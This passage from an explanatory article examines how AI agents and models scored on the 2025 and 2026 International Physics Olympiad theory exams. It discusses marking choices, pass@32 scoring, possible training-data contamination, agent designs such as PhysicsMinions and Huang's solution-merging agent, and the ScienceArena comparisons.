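Huang also didn't penalise missing steps if an expert could easily fill them in. The agent was told to write in as much detail as possible, but it still skipped some steps. Huang concedes that this marking rule is "a bit subjective" but expects most physics professors to agree with the results. Solutions that used a different method from the official one got full marks if an expert could verify them without filling any gaps.

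The last choice concerns a 0.9-point question on the galaxies problem, which asks for the orbital speed at every radius under MOND, a proposed alternative to dark matter. The marking scheme gives 0.1 points for how the speed behaves very far from the centre and 0.1 for how it behaves very close to it, although the question asks for neither. The agent always found the general formula but sometimes omitted these limits, and Huang didn't deduct anything. A team leader could have argued that a student shouldn't lose these points either, but a contestant marked strictly by the scheme would have lost up to 0.2 points for the same answer.

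## Other claims on the same exam, and the 2026 contest

Huang's agent scored 30 out of 30 in all five runs, the highest result reported on the 2025 theory exam. Several other systems have reached gold level on it, most of them with a language model marking the answers. The newest results raise a further doubt because the exam had been public for months before developers released the models used.

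### Results since September 2025

For the HIPHO benchmark, Yu and colleagues tested 30 models on the exam, and only three reached the benchmark's gold line of 19.7. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 22.7, GPT-5 scored 22.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 20.2. DeepSeek-R1 scored 18.5, the highest among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory, where most of the HIPHO team worked, then tried to get open-weight models to a gold-medal score. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *PhysicsMinions*, did this with an agent that can run on different base models. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *P1*, retrained Alibaba's text-only Qwen3 by reinforcement learning. They rewarded the model for correct final answers on about 5,000 physics problems, which raised its Olympiad score from 17.1 to 21.2. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *P1-VL*, applied a similar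 method to a version of Qwen3 that accepts images.

Outside that group, *SciAgent* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that routes each problem to a set of agents specialised in mathematics, physics or chemistry. Huang cites an evaluation in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 87.7%, or about 26.3 points.

| Date | System | Base model | Score (30) | Runs | Marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
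| Sep 2025 | Model alone (HIPHO) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.7 | 8 | model grader |
| Sep 2025 | PhysicsMinions | Intern-S1 | 20.8 | 3 | model grader |
| Sep 2025 | PhysicsMinions | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.5 | 3 | model grader |
| Sep 2025 | PhysicsMinions, "Pass@32" | Intern-S1 | 26.8 | best of 32 | model grader |
| Nov 2025 | Model alone | P1 | 21.2 | 8 | model grader |
| Nov 2025 | PhysicsMinions | P1 | 23.2 | 8 | model grader |
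| Late 2025 | SciAgent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0 | one score reported | model grader, checked by humans |
| Feb 2026 | Model alone | P1-VL | 21.0 | 8 | model grader |
| Feb 2026 | PhysicsMinions | P1-VL | 22.1 | 8 | model grader |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | probably Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.3 | not given | model grader |
| Mar 2026 | Huang's agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 30.0 | 5 | human |

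Every score in the table reaches both theory gold lines: the lowest score of any gold medallist (19.4 or 19.7) and the 37th-best theory score (20.8). PhysicsMinions with Intern-S1 scores exactly 20.8, P1-VL alone scores 0.2 points more and P1 alone 0.4 more, but a model grader can easily be wrong by 0.4 points.

SciAgent's 25.0 may contain an arithmetic error. The paper gives scores of 2.2, 2.2, 2.5 and 1.9 for the four parts of the galaxies problem, which add up to 8.8, but it gives the total as 9.6. If the part scores are right, SciAgent scored 24.2, still above Physics Supernova's 23.5. The two systems are closely related, though. Li and colleagues say they followed open-source code including that of Qiu's team, and their physics system also has an image analyser, a reviewer and a summariser running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The difference in scores could easily come from the marking. Li's experts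 checked a language model's marks instead of marking the solutions from scratch.

P1-VL with PhysicsMinions also, oddly, scored 1.1 points less than the text-only P1 did, although it could process the figures. Huang suspects that the figures were too hard for P1-VL and that misreading them hurt its score more than not having them would have. Alternatively, P1 may have had some information about the figures, since Luo and colleagues describe the earlier system as using image captions.

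### How PhysicsMinions works

Physics Supernova's manager decides for itself when to call a tool. PhysicsMinions follows a fixed route:

1. An "inspector" identifies the kind of figure and turns it into structured text. For a graph, this includes the axis labels, ranges and tick values, and features such as the peaks of each curve. Two further agents revise the description and check it against the image.
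2. A "solver" receives this text in place of the image and writes a solution, which another agent then revises.
3. A physics checker examines the units, constants and assumptions. If it finds a fault, the solution goes back for revision with a list of errors.
4. A general checker looks for unanswered parts, gaps in the reasoning and mistakes in the algebra or arithmetic. It can also send the solution back.
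5. The system accepts a solution that passes the checks twice in a row. After two failures in a row, the solver starts again.

On one question in the champagne problem, the loop raised Intern-S1's score from the 0.2 points it earned alone to the full 1.1. The physics checker detected wrong units in the expression for a characteristic time, and after that correction the general checker found an error in an earlier derivation.

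Yu, Yao and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see how much each contributed. Intern-S1 scored 15.9 alone and 20.8 with the full system. Giving the solver the raw images instead of structured text reduced the score to 18.6. The score was 19.1 with only the physics checker and 19.3 with only the general checker.

The PhysicsMinions paper compares its system with simpler ways of using extra computing, which the Physics Supernova paper does not do. Taking the best of three ordinary attempts gave 16.6 points, and having Intern-S1 repeatedly criticise and revise its own work gave 18.6. PhysicsMinions scored higher than both, but the comparison didn't control for the amount of computing used.

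Reading graphs remained difficult. On the spectrum in the galaxies problem, PhysicsMinions read two of the three peaks correctly but put the first at 0.04 MHz instead of 0.03. WebPlotDigitizer, which a person has to operate, was the only chart-reading tool the team found that got all three right.

### What Pass@32 measures

The 26.8 points for PhysicsMinions with Intern-S1 would rank fourth among the contestants, and the abstract of the paper makes that comparison. But it is the score of a composite made from 32 attempts. If *S*ₚⱼ is the mark for attempt *j* at problem *p*, then

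Pass@32 = Σₚ max(*S*ₚ₁, *S*ₚ₂, …, *S*ₚ₃₂)

The evaluators mark all 32 attempts and keep the highest score on each problem, so the system doesn't choose the best attempt itself. A contestant hands in one paper and has to choose what to submit without the markers' help.

Taking the best of 32 attempts can greatly raise a score. If a model has a one-in-ten chance of solving a one-point question, it averages 0.1 points on a single attempt, but the chance that at least one of 32 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9³² ≈ 97%. Taking the maximum also makes the score more vulnerable to marking errors, since one overgenerous mark among the 32 is enough to raise it.

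In HIPHO, "problem" generally means a single question, such as C.1. If the team used the word in that sense here, the composite score of 26.8 combines the best answers to dozens of separate questions.

The pass@32 result shows that the system can produce good solutions, and a reliable way of recognising them would raise its score. But the three-run average of 20.8 is still the figure to compare with a contestant's score.

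### How Huang's agent works

Huang's agent has to choose between its own attempts without knowing their marks. It takes the exam one question at a time and can refer to its earlier answers. On the clock problem, it writes four separate solutions to each question, merges them in pairs, then merges the two results into a final answer. At each merge, Huang prompts the model to look for errors in both solutions and write a correct one.

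The idea is that two conflicting answers make an error easier to find than a single answer does. Huang's best example is a question about the force on a mass displaced by a distance *X*. The correct result is

*T* ≈ [4*S*_b*S*_c / (*S*_b + *S*_c)] ρ*gX*

where the other symbols are constants. The force is positive, so it pushes the mass further from the centre. In 5 of the 20 raw solutions, the model added a minus sign, which turned the force into one that pulls the mass back, like a spring. On the next question, another 5 of 20 raw solutions added the minus sign while copying the correct result. Huang suspects that the model had seen too many springs in training. Merging removed the error every time.

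If errors are independent and one correct solution is enough for the merge to succeed, four solutions all fail on such a question once in 256 times, and two solutions once in 16. A two-solution agent would then have about an 88% chance of avoiding the error on both questions, which is close to Huang's rough estimate that such an agent would get full marks on the clock problem 90% of the time.

For the other two problems, Huang's agent writes only two raw solutions per question but adds a measuring step. It first solves the question without running code, then checks whether the solution relied on a measurement. If so, it starts a separate conversation containing only the figure and a description of the quantities needed. In that conversation, the model can read the figure directly or write a Python program that measures distances in pixels. Direct reading is sometimes better, such as when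 a point lies exactly on a grid line.

The agent measures each quantity three times and uses the median. A program that measures the wrong object can give a wildly wrong value. This would distort an average, but the median is still sound if the other two readings are. The agent then rewrites its solution with the new measurement.

Huang says this design can be simple because the base model is strong. A weaker model that misunderstood the physics could not get full marks with any workflow, but other strong models might with more checking.

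### Contamination

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has a knowledge cutoff of January 2025, six months before the exam, but Google released it on 19 February 2026, seven months after. Huang considers relying on the cutoff too optimistic.

Developers train these models in two stages. Pre-training uses an enormous amount of text, and post-training improves the model's reasoning with a smaller set of high-quality material. Pre-training is so expensive that developers often base several releases on the same pre-trained model. The published cutoff probably describes only the pre-training data, so post-training can still include newer problems. Olympiad problems with full solutions and marking schemes would be obvious candidates for inclusion.

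There is no direct evidence that this happened. The repeated sign errors are slight evidence against memorisation, since a model reciting the official solution should not get the direction of a force wrong a quarter of the time. But a model could have learned from the solutions without being able to recite them. Huang considers the risk the same for Gemini 3 Deep Think, because Google's announcement suggests that it runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

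A model released before the exam is much less likely to have trained on its problems. According to *ScienceArena* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 13 science Olympiad exams, Google released the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 17 June 2025, 34 days before the theory exam. If Qiu and colleagues used that version or an earlier one, the problems could not have been in its training data unless they had leaked. GPT-5 came out in August, so its release date does not rule out that it trained on the problems before scoring 22.3 in HIPHO.

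Huang wrote in March 2026 that the Physics Supernova study was the only evaluation on this exam with both an uncontaminated model and human marking. SciAgent, which Huang doesn't list, comes close to meeting both conditions, since it used Gemini 2.5 Pro and human experts reviewed its marks. Zhao and colleagues have since added a clearer case, in which two former physics Olympiad gold medallists jointly marked Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers and gave it 24.1 points.

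That score differs from the 21.4 that Qiu's markers had given the same model without tools and the 22.7 it got from HIPHO's grader. The three scores span 2.7 points, more than the 2.1 that Physics Supernova's tools added. Differences in prompting, marking and chance could all contribute, so ranking agents from different papers by a point or two is unreliable. Physics Supernova's gain is best judged against the base model in its own paper.

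### Agents designed after the exam

Even if the model had not seen the exam in training, the people who built the agent could have used their knowledge of it. Qiu's team published Physics Supernova six weeks after the exam, when it was already clear that the galaxies problem depended on accurate graph reading. An image tool is a sensible addition to any physics agent, but the team may have chosen or adjusted it with these problems in mind. The paper's ablations can't detect this, because they use the same exam.

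PhysicsMinions offers a measurable example. Its main setting is the number of consecutive checks that a solution must pass, and Yu, Yao and colleagues tried five values on the 2025 exam with Intern-S1:

| Consecutive checks required | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 18.4 | 20.8 | 18.6 | 18.8 | 18.9 |

Only the chosen setting, two, reaches any gold line. The team suggests that more checks lead to overthinking, but the other four settings score almost the same, and each score is an average of three runs, so the single peak could be partly luck. The system still seems to help, since all four other settings beat Intern-S1 alone, and it later raised P1's score by 2.0 points and P1-VL's by 1.1. The evidence that it took Intern-S1 to gold is much weaker than the evidence that it improves scores.

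Chen and colleagues trained P1 on Olympiad problems from 2023 and earlier, which kept the 2025 exam out of its training set, but they tracked its score on that exam during training. Any decision they based on those scores would have fitted the model to the test. P1's result on the 2025 Chinese Physics Olympiad is a useful check. Human experts gave it 227 out of 320 points on the theory exam, while the best human medallist scored 199.

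Huang acknowledges looking for a combination of methods that would get full marks on this exam. The agent uses four solutions per question on the clock problem and two on the others, and skips the measuring step where the exam doesn't require it. Huang says these choices only save money, since using the fuller version throughout would not lower the score. That is plausible, but the general design came from work on known problems. Freezing an agent and running it on the next year's exam would settle the matter.

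### ScienceArena and the 2026 exam

In August 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested 14 recent models, without agents, on the 2025 and 2026 theory exams. On the 2025 exam, ten reached the stricter gold threshold of 20.8. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 29.45, slightly above the best contestant's 29.2, which suggests most of Huang's perfect score came from the base model.

ScienceArena uses a much higher reference score for gold, 23.4, which only six models reached. Li and colleagues report 23.4 as the gold medallists' average theory score. ScienceArena's reference is therefore probably an average too, so a model that scored below it did not necessarily miss gold.

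The models worked through the questions one at a time. In a separate comparison on four models, this raised IPhO scores by 2.8 to 4.8 points over asking for the whole solution at once. How evaluators present the exam can therefore affect scores more than Physics Supernova's tools did. For the 2025 exam, the models also received the figures as text, which may have spared them some of the measuring that contestants had to do.

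The 2026 results are more striking:

| Model | IPhO 2025 | IPhO 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.45 | 29.75 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 26.52 | 29.75 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 26.41 | 29.75 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.11 | 29.75 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 25.10 | 29.75 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22.08 | 29.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22.29 | 26.05 |

All 14 models have release dates before the July 2026 exam, and all 14 scored higher on it than on the 2025 exam. If memorised solutions were the main reason for their high scores on the older exam, they should have scored lower on the newer one. The comparison is imperfect, because the 2026 exam may have been easier and eight of the models received its original page images. Zhao and colleagues also warn that they could not confirm which model version each service used or its training cutoff. Even so, the results make it unlikely that recent models need to have seen an Olympiad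 exam to do very well on it.

Gemini 3.5 Flash marked all the 2026 answers, including its own. The team had calibrated its marking system against the marks the medallists had given five older models, and the totals agreed to within one point on the 2025 physics and chemistry exams. But the team refined the system on those same answers, so the agreement may be weaker on new ones. Six models lost exactly 0.25 points, and GPT-5.5 got 29.75 in every repeat run, so there may be one marking point that the models consistently miss or the grader never awards.
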